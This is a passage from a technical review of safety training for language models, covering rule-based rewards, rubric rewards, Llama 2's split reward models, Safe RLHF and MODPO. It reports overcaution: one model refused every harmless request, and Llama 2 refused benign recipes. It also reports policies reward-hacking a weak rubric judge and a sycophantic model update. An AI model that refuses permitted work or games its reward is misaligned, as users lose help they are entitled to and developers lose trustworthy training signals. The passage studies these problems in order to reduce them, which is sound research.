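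Mu and colleagues' system has some protection against this, because it also sorts replies into five classes, from "ideal" to "disallowed". It calculates the probability of each class by multiplying the probabilities of the propositions that define it, then rescaling. An ideal hard refusal has to meet every requirement, so one clear failure brings the probability of "ideal" close to zero. The weighted sum includes the five class probabilities as extra features, which brings the total to 20 for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for requests that the model should answer. GPT-5's training later applied a similar idea to the whole reward by multiplying helpfulness by safety.

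### The weights come from comparisons too

Mu and colleagues didn't choose these weights themselves. They fitted them to ranked replies, which they generated for about 6,700 prompts. For a prompt that called for a hard refusal, a model wrote one perfect refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults and one reply with disallowed content. The policy already implies the ranking, so no human had to judge these replies. With $y_w$ for the better reply in a pair and $y_l$ for the worse, the loss is the average of

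$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_l) - R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_w)\big).$$

This hinge loss is zero when the better reply leads by at least 1. The brief refusal in the table leads by 1.46, so the pair has no loss. If the weight on judgmental language were −1, the lead would be 0.53 and the loss 0.47. Training would then lower the weight to about −1.5 if nothing else changed.

So rule-based rewards are partly preference learning, and the fitting step has some of the same limits. Like IPO's fixed target, the hinge loss keeps the gap between two replies' scores from growing without limit, but it requires the same margin whether the worse reply is a scolding refusal or working malware. A developer who considers scolding almost as bad as malware would have to set weights by hand.

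Unlike an ordinary reward model, the rule-based system states the rule against scolding in the grader's instructions, so the comparisons have to determine only about 20 weights. An ordinary reward model has to learn from examples that scolding is bad, and what it learns is spread across its millions or billions of parameters. Fitting the 20 or so weights took a couple of minutes on an ordinary laptop, and about 300 prompts per response type were enough. The grader also judges one reply at a time, so it can flag malware even when both replies in a pair contain it.

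A developer can also set the weights by hand instead of fitting them to comparisons. Mu and colleagues tried fixed weights of 1 for an ideal reply, ⅓ for one with minor faults of style, −⅓ for an unacceptable or illogical one and −1 for disallowed content. They also tried ten times those values. Both versions generally led to more over-refusal than the fitted weights. However, the larger weights made the model about as safe as one trained on human safety labels, and it over-refused much less. The fitted weights probably did better because fitting takes the reward model's scores into account and corrects them only as far as the ranking requires.

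### Results with human evaluators

The main experiment compared three models of roughly GPT-4's size. One was trained on only the helpfulness data, another also used human safety labels, and the last used the rule-based reward in place of those labels. Members of the research team judged replies without knowing which model had produced them. The F1 score in the last column is the harmonic mean of the other two figures.

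| Training | No unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| With rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The rule-based model refused about 3% of harmless requests, compared with 15% for the model trained on human labels. However, it also produced some unsafe content, while the other model produced none. Based on these figures, a developer who cares only about preventing harm would choose the human labels. Using the F1 score is a policy choice because it treats both kinds of error as equally bad.

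The advantage over helpfulness training alone is less certain. The gap of 1.3 points in F1 is only slightly larger than its statistical uncertainty, and only 70 of the 353 prompts called for a hard refusal. The difference is clearer in a larger test of 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations. Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, classified 95.2% of the rule-based model's replies as safe, compared with 85.7% for the helpfulness-only model and 98.8% for the human-labelled model.

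The size of the over-refusal gap also depends on the prompts. On 198 harmless prompts from XSTest, the human-labelled model refused only 4.5% and the rule-based one 0.5%. These prompts also made up most of the harmless requests in the human evaluation, so the human-labelled model's refusals there seem to have come mainly from the other 85 or so. Those were requests from real users that a moderation system had flagged as unsafe but the researchers judged harmless, roughly the kind a cautious model would be expected to get wrong. The model also made some stranger mistakes, such as apologising and saying it couldn't assist when asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball.

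### The run that refused everything

The model trained on human-labelled data in these results was a second attempt. The first model refused every harmless request, which also gave it a perfect safety score.

The annotators had worked on similar prompts for months and had detailed scoring instructions. For each prompt, they sampled four replies, rated them from 1 to 7 and supplied an ideal reply. The instructions called for diverse replies but didn't specify how many harmless prompts should have a refusal among the four. Only a third of the harmless prompts came with a low-rated refusal.

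There were as many harmless prompts as prompts that called for a hard refusal, so refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as they appeared as bad ones. The reward model learned to score a refusal of a harmless request almost as high as a helpful answer, so the policy could refuse everything while losing very little reward.

The safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, but they were enough to ruin the model. The other 99% contained no unsafe requests and therefore probably few refusals, so nearly everything the reward model learned about refusing would have come from the safety comparisons.

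To correct the data, the researchers replaced one of the weaker replies to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a handwritten list of about 50. The rule-based reward doesn't need this correction, because the grader detects when the policy refuses a harmless request during training and the reward falls, even if no dataset includes such a reply.

### Would better pairs have been enough?

One could object that this was just a mistake in data collection. The pairs lacked an obvious kind of example, and adding it turned a model that refused everything into one that answered 85% of harmless requests. Preference pairs can express the rule "don't refuse harmless requests", so a careful team might not need a grader.

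The corrected model still refused five times as many harmless requests as the rule-based one. When Mu and colleagues added the rule-based reward to the reward model trained on the corrected human labels, over-refusals fell by 16 percentage points in a smaller policy model. So the corrected pairs hadn't conveyed all the rules for when to refuse.

This doesn't prove that pairwise data couldn't have achieved the same result. The added refusals all came from one short list, and another round of collection might have helped more. The two models also learned from different examples during supervised fine-tuning. Some of the difference may reflect how each model balanced safety against over-refusal, since the human-labelled model was the safest of the three. The researchers could shift this balance just by changing the ratio of prompts to refuse to prompts to answer, but they didn't tune the ratio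 separately for each method.

The case for rules is stronger when it comes to saving time and data. Mu and colleagues found the problem with the pairs only after a full run of reinforcement learning, and fixing such a problem can mean collecting data again. A faulty grader instruction is quicker to find and edit, and the edit applies to every reply at once. The grader needed 518 human-labelled replies. When the researchers cut the human safety data to the same number, the model trained on it was somewhat worse than the rule-based one on both safety and over-refusal, though different people had labelled the two sets.

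Rule-based rewards still need balanced data. At first the rule-based model wrote poor soft refusals, even though the reward described good ones in detail. There were only about a quarter as many soft-refusal prompts as prompts the model should answer, and the style improved when the researchers made the numbers roughly equal. In this case the reward represented the goal well enough, but too few training prompts called for a soft refusal.

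### Turning written principles into pairs

Anthropic had already used written rules in another way. *Constitutional AI* (2022) trains a harmless assistant from a short list of principles, with no human labels for harm. One aim was to remove the evasive replies that Anthropic's earlier helpful-and-harmless model had learned to give. According to the paper's summary page, in the reinforcement-learning stage a model judges which of two replies is better, a preference model learns from these judgements, and its score becomes the reward. A policy memo from Anthropic (2023) gives an example of a principle: "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?"

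Constitutional AI uses rules to make preference pairs, and the reward model has to infer the rules from those pairs. Mu and colleagues object that information can get lost in this process, as it did with their human labels. If no pair contains a refusal of a harmless request, even a clearly written principle against over-refusal has no effect on the data.

OpenAI's researchers also object that broad principles leave the judging model to decide what counts as harmful. This objection is weaker, because developers can write detailed principles. In Anthropic's *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, the largest models learned to be harmless assistants from a principle that amounted to "do what's best for humanity", but more detailed constitutions gave finer control over particular harms.

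Pairs that a model labels are also much cheaper to fix than pairs that people label. If the data lacks refusals of harmless requests, a developer can generate some and have the model judge them. A comparison may also capture qualities that no list of propositions covers, such as how well a refusal explains its objection. Anthropic reports in its memo that crowdworkers found the resulting models both more helpful and more harmless than ones trained with standard RLHF. Mu and colleagues didn't use Constitutional AI as a baseline, so their experiments don't show which way of using rules works better.

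### How good the grader has to be

The reliability of a rule-based reward depends on the model that applies the rules. Mu and colleagues tested graders of four sizes on their human-labelled replies. Average accuracy rose from 44% for the smallest, which is worse than guessing, to 68%, 75% and 94% for the largest. The largest grader's accuracy was 98% for statements of inability to comply, 91% for judgmental language, 88% for gentle encouragement to seek help and 83% for whether a reply fully complied. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers had tuned the grader's instructions on the same replies.

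Mu and colleagues then trained medium-sized policies against each grader. Safety hardly changed with the grader's size, but over-refusal fell as the grader improved. The style of hard refusals was good with the smallest grader, worse with the middle sizes and good again with the largest. They think that a weak grader mostly encourages refusal, so the policy learns to refuse well, while a somewhat better grader reduces refusals but can't yet train good style. A developer who checked only whether the model produced unsafe content might not notice that the grader was poor.

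The automatic evaluation also relied on the grader's propositions. If the grader wrongly accepted a phrase, the error could raise both the training reward and the evaluation score. The human evaluation is the main safeguard against this, and it gives no sign that the automatic scores were inflated. On the automatic tests, the rule-based model scored 94.0% for safety and 95.0% for not over-refusing, slightly below the human figures, although the prompts were different.

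A grader's confidence matters as well as its accuracy, because it changes how much influence each criterion has, even when the weights are equal. Suppose a grader gives judgmental replies a 0.95 probability of being judgmental and other replies 0.02. Condescension is harder to spot, so it gives condescending replies only a 0.6 probability of being condescending and other replies 0.3. With a weight of −2 on each criterion, judgmental language lowers a reply's reward by about 1.9 points and condescension by only 0.6. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with a 7-billion-parameter grader. On average, the grader's probability was 0.71 higher for replies that met a criterion than for replies that didn't, but this gap varied a lot between criteria (standard deviation about 0.35).

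When Fan and colleagues rescaled the probabilities to give every criterion the same gap, the share of reply groups that the reward ranked entirely correctly fell from 74.6% to 71.7%, even though they used the true labels to get the scaling right. This was partly because stretching a small gap also magnifies the grader's errors on that criterion. Mu and colleagues instead fitted the weights to ranked replies, which takes the gaps into account automatically, unlike having a developer set the weights by hand.

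### From refusal rules to rubrics

Mu and colleagues expected their method to suit behaviour that breaks down into easily judged statements, and to be harder to use for tasks like writing a good essay. Since 2025, researchers have applied the idea well beyond refusals, calling it rubric-based rewards. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) covers uses from open-ended questions to mathematics, where a rubric can penalise bad reasoning even when the answer is correct.

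The main change is that each prompt gets its own rules. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or science question, with each criterion labelled as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. The model scored 35.9% after training with rubrics and 23.9% after training with a judge that rated replies from 1 to 10. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than criteria written for each prompt. The best results came from showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score, rather than adding up the weights of separate criteria. HealthBench also scores replies by rubric, so training and test overlap here too.

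The judge in that experiment, GPT-4o mini, may have been too weak. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared it with a panel of three stronger models, and its verdicts matched the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria. When they trained a policy against it, the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a judge that matched the panel on 92% of verdicts, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Models can also exploit ordinary reward terms, as GPT-4o's sycophantic update suggests.

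These rubric systems mostly train the policy with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several replies to a prompt and adjusts each reward $R_i$ to

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation come from the group. This step discards some of what the rules express. Suppose three of four replies are brief refusals worth 7 each, and the fourth is a scolding refusal worth 6. The adjusted rewards are 0.58 for each brief refusal and −1.73 for the scolding one. If the fourth reply is malware worth 1, the adjusted rewards are exactly the same, so training discourages scolding in the first group as strongly as malware in the second. The size of the difference matters only when a group contains replies of at least three different values. A developer can write down an absolute score for every reply and still train on little more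 than comparisons.

In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) come close to directly comparing rules used as a reward with the same rules used to choose preference pairs. They trained agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, and scored each attempt on its choice of tools, the inputs to those tools, and the safety and helpfulness of the final reply. One version used this score as the reward for GRPO. For the other, they sampled 12 attempts at each task from the untrained model and used the highest- and lowest-scoring as a preference pair for DPO. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, including those for a simpler reward that checked only whether the agent had refused, whether it had used any tools and whether those tools were safe.

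| Training | Average risk (lower is better) | Accuracy in using tools |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 83.7% |
| DPO on pairs from the rubric | 37.6% | 60.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, simple rules | 24.2% | 80.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, rubric | 15.9% | 79.5% |

The rubric worked much better as a reward than as a source of pairs. Each pair kept only two of 12 attempts and didn't show how much better one was than the other. The pairs also stayed the same throughout training, while the reinforcement-learning runs scored new attempts as the policy changed. Even the simple rules beat DPO by a wide margin, so fresh sampling probably explains more of the gap than the rubric's detail. Loye and colleagues didn't test online DPO, which would have helped separate the two explanations. They also gave DPO the same learning rate as the other methods, which may not have suited it. On the two other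 models they tested, DPO left the agents repeating text or unable to use tools. These results all concern safe tool use, which is easier to check than tone.

Written rules can also guide comparisons directly. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, argue that a judge struggles to give consistent absolute scores for subjective qualities. Their judge identifies how two replies differ, writes criteria to fit those differences and compares the replies on each criterion. Replies receive a separate bonus or penalty for requirements that the system can verify from a single reply, such as a length limit. A model trained this way averaged 71.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 69.4 when the judge applied the same principles to one reply at a time and 68.4 with an ordinary reward model. The gains are modest, and the ordinary reward model did slightly better on EQ-Bench, a test of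 emotional understanding. A similar system for refusals would have a grader check each reply for disallowed content and use comparisons to decide which of two safe refusals is less condescending.

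## Separate helpfulness and safety scores in Llama 2 and Safe RLHF

Developers can also fit one score to helpfulness pairs and another to harmlessness pairs, then decide how to combine them. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) uses a rule that switches between the two scores to train its chat models. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) maximises helpfulness while trying to hold the average harm score below a limit.

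### Llama 2's two reward models

Meta's researchers thought that the conflict between helping and refusing would make a single reward model hard to train, because it would have to identify dangerous requests as well as better replies. They collected about 1.4 million comparisons, with separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. For the safety data, annotators wrote prompts that might provoke unsafe behaviour, chose the safer of two replies and recorded whether each reply was safe.

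The safety labels matter because only 18% of the safety pairs compared a safe reply with an unsafe one. In 47% of the pairs both replies were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. Adding a loss term for the labels barely changed the safety model's accuracy at ranking pairs, which rose from 63.7% to 64.5%. However, the share of unsafe replies that scored below 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 73.0% to 90.4%. The labels had mostly changed the level of the scores, which comparisons don't determine. Lowering every score would also have raised the share below 0.5, so the result doesn't prove that the new level was right.

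Meta also used the strength of annotators' preferences, which Anthropic had recorded but mostly ignored. Meta's loss function required a wider score gap when an annotator called a reply "significantly better" than when the two replies were close. With the larger of two sets of margins, the helpfulness model's accuracy on the "significantly better" pairs rose from 79.1% to 80.7%, while its overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 62.9%.

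### A rule that switches between scores

Let $R_h$ be the helpfulness score and $R_s$ the safety score, both between 0 and 1. Llama 2's reward was

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if the prompt is flagged as risky, or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15,\\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Meta then rescaled the result before training. On a test set, 89% of the replies below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe replies. The other 45% would be scored on helpfulness alone unless their prompts were flagged, which means much of the protection came from flagging prompts.

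*Llama 2* gives both scores for several replies to one request for "hilariously spicy" jokes to use at a comedy roast. The replies come from models trained with increasing amounts of safety data. The last three columns show the results of applying the rule and a plain sum to those scores.

| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Rule, no flag | Rule, flagged | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh jokes | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
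| Jokes with a caution | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| Refusal, then milder jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 1.39 |
| Refusal with general advice | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.94 | 1.35 |
| Similar refusal, most safety data | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 1.31 |

Without a flag, the rule puts the harsh jokes last and ranks everything else by helpfulness. No weighted sum of the two scores can produce this order, because the weight on safety would have to be below about 0.25 to rank the jokes with a caution above the refusal with milder jokes, but above about 0.31 to rank the last refusal above the harsh jokes. The rule makes safety decisive below a certain level and irrelevant above it, whereas a weighted sum counts every improvement in safety equally.

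When a prompt is flagged, the reward depends only on the safety score. The refusal that offers general advice scores 0.94 and the one that also offers milder jokes scores 0.91, although the second is probably the better reply. Training on this reward doesn't steer a policy towards the most useful safe reply to a flagged prompt, unless that reply also happens to score higher on safety.

The rule can also reward an unsafe reply more than a safe one. If the prompt isn't flagged, an unsafe reply can earn up to 0.15, while a safe but useless one earns its helpfulness score, which may be lower. In another of Meta's examples, a model declined an invitation to get pizza because the prompt called pineapple topping "an abomination". This refusal scored 0.70 for safety and 0.04 for helpfulness, so without a flag it would earn less than the harsh jokes.

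### Over-refusal in Llama 2

Meta trained models on about 900,000 helpfulness examples and different amounts of safety data, from none to about 100,000 examples, then measured how often they refused harmless prompts. With more safety data, the refusal rate rose from 0.006% to 0.05% on ordinary prompts (from one refusal to eight) and from 15% to 27% on 210 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. The model trained on all the safety data refused to give a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, because it misread the name as a drug, and wouldn't explain how to make "a bomb drink" for a party.

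The average helpfulness score stayed about the same, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the over-refusal. The experiment varied the safety data but kept the reward rule fixed, so it doesn't show how much of the over-refusal came from ignoring helpfulness on flagged prompts. Even the model trained with no safety data wrongly refused about 15% of the difficult prompts.

### Giving harm a zero point

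Dai and colleagues had annotators judge each reply against 14 categories of harm, including violence, privacy violations and self-harm. A reply counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. Annotators then ranked replies to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

Asking about helpfulness and safety separately made annotators more consistent. They agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. In quality checks, researchers approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

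An ordinary reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels went into a cost model $C(x,y)$, in which higher values mean more harm. Let $y_h$ be the more harmful reply in a pair and $y_\ell$ the less harmful one, and let $s$ be $+1$ for a reply labelled unsafe and $-1$ for one labelled safe. The cost model's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_h)-C(x,y_\ell)\big) + \log\sigma\big(s_h\,C(x,y_h)\big) + \log\sigma\big(s_\ell\,C(x,y_\ell)\big)\Big].$$

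The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push the costs of unsafe replies above zero and those of safe replies below it. Dai and colleagues interpret each safety label as a comparison with an imaginary zero-cost reply on the border between safe and unsafe.

Suppose an unsafe reply has a cost of 2 and a safe one has a cost of −2. The comparison term of the loss is then 0.02, and the two label terms total 0.25. If we add 5 to both costs, the comparison term stays at 0.02, but the label terms rise to 3.05, almost all of it from the safe reply, which now has a positive cost. The label terms therefore fix the zero point of the cost scale, which gives a limit such as "average cost at most zero" a definite meaning.

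The penalty on large scores that Dai and colleagues added in later rounds would also set the constant, but not usefully. With comparisons alone, it would centre each pair's scores on zero, so one of two unsafe replies would get a negative cost merely for being less bad than the other.

Labels alone didn't work well as a training signal. When the researchers used the output of a safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less than with the full cost model. They think the comparisons give the policy a direction to move in and the labels indicate how far it still has to go.

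### A weight that changes during training

Dai and colleagues wanted to maximise helpfulness while keeping the cost of every reply at or below zero. They found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le b,$$

where both averages run over training prompts and the policy's replies. They set $b$ by hand, at 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two.

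To enforce the limit, they used a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a weight that rises while the average cost is too high and falls while it is below the limit. At any moment, the policy trains on $(R-\lambda C)/(1+\lambda)$, together with a KL penalty. When $\lambda$ is 1, helpfulness and cost have equal weight. When it is 3, cost has three-quarters of the weight. After each step, the multiplier changes by

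$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\big(\bar C_k - b\big),$$

where $\bar C_k$ is a moving average of recent costs and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. In the third round, $\lambda$ started at 1 and $\alpha$ was 0.04. An average cost of −1 would have been 2 above the limit, which would have raised $\lambda$ from 1 to about 1.08 in a single step. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same update to multimodal models.

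Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small model that had learned to follow instructions but had little safety training. From the second round, researchers also wrote new attacks on the latest model. The share of harmful replies on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45% over the three rounds, according to human labellers. Helpfulness improved too. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. (Elo is a rating system from chess that is based on wins and losses.)

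These figures show that the whole process worked, but that process included three rounds of new data as well as the multiplier. To test the multiplier, the researchers trained models with the reward $R-\nu C$ at seven fixed weights $\nu$: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. They had GPT-4 compare each model's replies with Alpaca's. Very low or high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but Safe RLHF still beat them.

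### Can one number express a limit?

Despite that result, a single reward can express a limit on average cost. Once $\lambda$ stops changing, the policy is maximising an ordinary scalar reward, $R-\lambda C$, minus a KL penalty. If the policy can be any distribution over replies, and at least one such distribution has an average cost below the limit, then for some fixed $\lambda$ the optimal policy is also the best policy under the limit. This is because the objective is concave in the reply probabilities and the average cost is linear in them.

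The hard part is finding the right $\lambda$. Suppose every prompt in a set is a dangerous request with two possible replies. The harmful answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of 2, and the refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −2. The limit on average cost is −1, which allows harmful answers up to 25% of the time, and $\beta$ is 1. The right $\lambda$ depends on how often the reference model gives the harmful answer.

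| Harmful answers, reference model | Multiplier that just meets the limit | Harmful answers with λ = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.32 | 75% |
| 50% | 0.77 | 25% |
| 10% | 0.23 | 4% |

A weight that is right for one model leaves another far over the limit and makes a third more cautious than the limit requires. In Safe RLHF, each round used the previous round's finished model as its reference model, so the right weight probably changed between rounds. The right weight also depends on the mix of prompts, because dangerous requests raise the average cost and ordinary ones lower it.

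Safe RLHF's advantage over fixed weights is therefore better evidence about how to find a good policy than about what a scalar reward can represent. The best fixed weight may have been between two of the seven the researchers tried. The KL penalty may also have contributed to the advantage. Safe RLHF divides the reward by $1+\lambda$, so the reward stays in proportion to the penalty as $\lambda$ grows. The fixed-weight reward, as Dai and colleagues write it, lacks this correction. With a weight of 100 on cost, the KL penalty would do little to keep the policy near the reference model.

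The equivalence has exceptions. Without a KL penalty, the right multiplier in the example would be 0.5, which gives both replies a reward of 1. The policy would then earn the same scalar reward however often it gave the harmful answer, while the limit would still cap that answer at 25%. A real network also can't produce every possible distribution over replies, so some policies that satisfy the limit may not be optimal under any fixed weight.

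An adjustable multiplier isn't always reliable either. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, points out that such methods often enforce constraints weakly or oscillate around the limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty. In general, a fixed penalty can enforce a limit exactly if it is large enough and applies only to the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. In the example, any weight above 1.32 would work for all three reference models. But such a penalty depends on the policy's average cost, so a developer can't assign it to each reply separately.

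Developers can also wait until after training to choose how to weigh reward against cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's parameters unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates text.

*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhou, Chen and He, 2026) argues more broadly that some goals shouldn't be traded against each other at all. Helpfulness, for example, shouldn't make up for a privacy violation. The paper holds that a scalar reward is valid only when its goals are measurable, comparable, stable across contexts and legitimately tradeable. A scalar can forbid such trades with a large enough penalty, so the objection is stronger against weighted averages than against scalars in general. The paper also stresses that a system must identify which constraints apply in a given context, which Llama 2 did crudely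 by flagging risky prompts.

### Average limits can hide rare harms

*Safe RLHF* limits the average cost, so very safe replies can make up for harmful ones. If safe replies have a cost of −5 and harmful replies have a cost of 5, an average limit of −3 allows one harmful reply in five. Adding harmless prompts loosens the limit further. If they make up half of all prompts and get safe answers, the policy can answer 40% of the dangerous prompts harmfully and still meet the limit. The limit therefore didn't guarantee the final model's much lower rate of about one harmful reply in 40.

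Comparisons and safe-or-unsafe labels also don't record how severe a harm is, so the average cost might barely change when a rare reply is catastrophic. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) claims that constrained training gives a stronger safety guarantee than avoiding low rewards does. It also calls even infrequent dangerous outputs unacceptable, but a limit on average cost doesn't enforce that standard.

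A limit on each reply's cost removes the trade. Subtracting a large constant, say 20, from the reward of any reply whose cost is above zero approximates this limit with a scalar reward. Safe replies keep their helpfulness scores, so the policy has no incentive to choose the safest of them. With $\beta=1$, the penalty divides the odds of an unsafe reply by about 500 million. The odds never reach zero, because a language model gives every reply some probability. Guaranteeing that no unsafe reply gets through would require a filter on the finished text, which would be only as accurate as the cost model.

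A developer could instead limit how often harm occurs by replacing each cost with 1 if it is above zero and 0 otherwise, then capping the average at 0.01. At most 1% of replies could then be harmful, and extra-safe replies couldn't make up for harmful ones. But this treats all harms as equal, so a developer who cares about severity would need separate caps for the worst categories.

Some newer methods are designed to make the limit more dependable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a safety test on held-out data after training. The method returns the model only if an upper confidence bound on its cost meets the safety criterion. This protects against accepting a model that looked safe by chance in a small sample, but it can't correct a cost model that scores dangerous replies as safe.

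RAD, a 2026 method summarised in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. The simplest constraint of this kind requires the new model to exceed any given cost level no more often than a comparison model does. The new model then can't offset a few terrible replies by making many others slightly safer.

### Putting safety first

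A lexicographic order ranks replies by safety first and uses helpfulness only to break ties. If both scores can take any value in a range, no single number calculated from them can reproduce this order. Each safety level would need its own interval of numbers for the possible helpfulness scores, and there are too many safety levels for the intervals to fit without overlapping. If the scores have only a few levels, however, adding them with a very large weight on safety does reproduce the order.

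Developers probably don't want such a strict priority. For the comedy roast, it would favour the refusal that scored 0.94 for safety over the one that scored 0.91 and offered milder jokes. A more sensible rule is to choose the most helpful reply among those that are safe enough.

*SPA* (2025) treats harmlessness as the primary goal and helpfulness as secondary. It describes fully optimising harmlessness before starting on helpfulness as infeasible, so it approximates the priority with specially constructed preference pairs. Agnihotri's method, MOPO, instead maximises one goal while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds.

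Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, compared Safe RLHF with a safety-first rule for DPO, which prefers the more helpful reply if both are safe and the more harmless one otherwise. They also used reinforcement learning to train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness, then averaged their weights. The table lists scores from GPT-4o for helpfulness, then harmlessness. Higher scores are better.

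| Base model | Safe RLHF | Safety-first DPO | Averaged models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.36 / 7.48 | 5.34 / 6.37 | 5.55 / 8.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.94 / 8.44 | 5.60 / 6.53 | 5.81 / 8.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.40 / 8.47 | 4.90 / 6.31 | 4.90 / 8.70 |

The safety-first rule produced the least harmless model in every row, even though its labels never put helpfulness above safety when a reply was unsafe. Prioritizing safety in the labels determines which reply wins each pair, but it doesn't limit how often the trained model is harmful. However, the models compared were also trained with different methods, and safety-first DPO scored better than Safe RLHF on a separate toxicity classifier for both Llama models.

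Safe RLHF did well on Llama 3.1 8B but made Mistral much less helpful. Liang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive emphasis on harmlessness. The limit or learning rates may have needed adjusting for Mistral, but an unstable training run could have had the same effect. The averaged models had no explicit limit, yet they were more harmless than Safe RLHF in all three cases and more helpful in two.

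## Preference-pair methods that add safety labels or a second objective

The safety-first labels in Liang and colleagues' comparison did poorly, but other researchers have had more success balancing helpfulness and harmlessness without reinforcement learning. Their methods keep DPO's simple training procedure and add information to the preference pairs, such as a second score or a safety label.

### Shifting the DPO loss by a second score

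Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, proposed multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO). It trains on preference pairs for one objective, in this case helpfulness, and shifts the loss on each pair according to how harmless the two replies are.

Let $r_h$ be a helpfulness score, $r_s$ a harmlessness score and $\alpha$ the weight on helpfulness, between 0 and 1. The goal is the best policy for the combined reward $\alpha r_h + (1-\alpha) r_s$, with the usual KL penalty. Write $\ell(y)$ for the log-ratio $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. The DPO derivation showed that, at the optimum, the reward gap between two replies equals $\beta$ times the gap between their log-ratios. So

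$$\alpha\big[r_h(y_1)-r_h(y_2)\big] + (1-\alpha)\big[r_s(y_1)-r_s(y_2)\big] = \beta\big[\ell(y_1)-\ell(y_2)\big].$$

Raters who compare replies for helpfulness reveal only the first gap. Solve for it:

$$r_h(y_1)-r_h(y_2) = \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\big[\ell(y_1)-\ell(y_2)\big] - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\big[r_s(y_1)-r_s(y_2)\big].$$

Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry loss, with $\ell_\theta$ for the policy in training, gives

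$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\big[\ell_\theta(y_w)-\ell_\theta(y_l)\big] - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\big[r_s(y_w)-r_s(y_l)\big]\right)\right],$$

where the average runs over the helpfulness pairs. The second term is the margin. When $\alpha$ is 1 it disappears and the loss is ordinary DPO. An unknown constant in $r_s$ cancels, as it did in a weighted sum, so MODPO doesn't need a harmlessness score with a meaningful zero.

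Suppose a user asks for malware, and the harmful answer scores 1 point higher than a refusal on helpfulness but 3 points lower on harmlessness. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the refusal's combined reward is 1 point higher, but raters who judge only helpfulness choose the harmful answer 73% of the time. The table shows how strongly each label pushes the policy at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference model and both log-ratios are zero. The push is the slope of the loss with respect to the expression inside $\sigma$.

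| Method | Label favours harmful answer (73%) | Label favours refusal (27%) | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 towards harmful answer | 0.50 towards refusal | 0.23 towards harmful answer |
| MODPO | 0.05 towards harmful answer | 0.95 towards refusal | 0.22 towards refusal |

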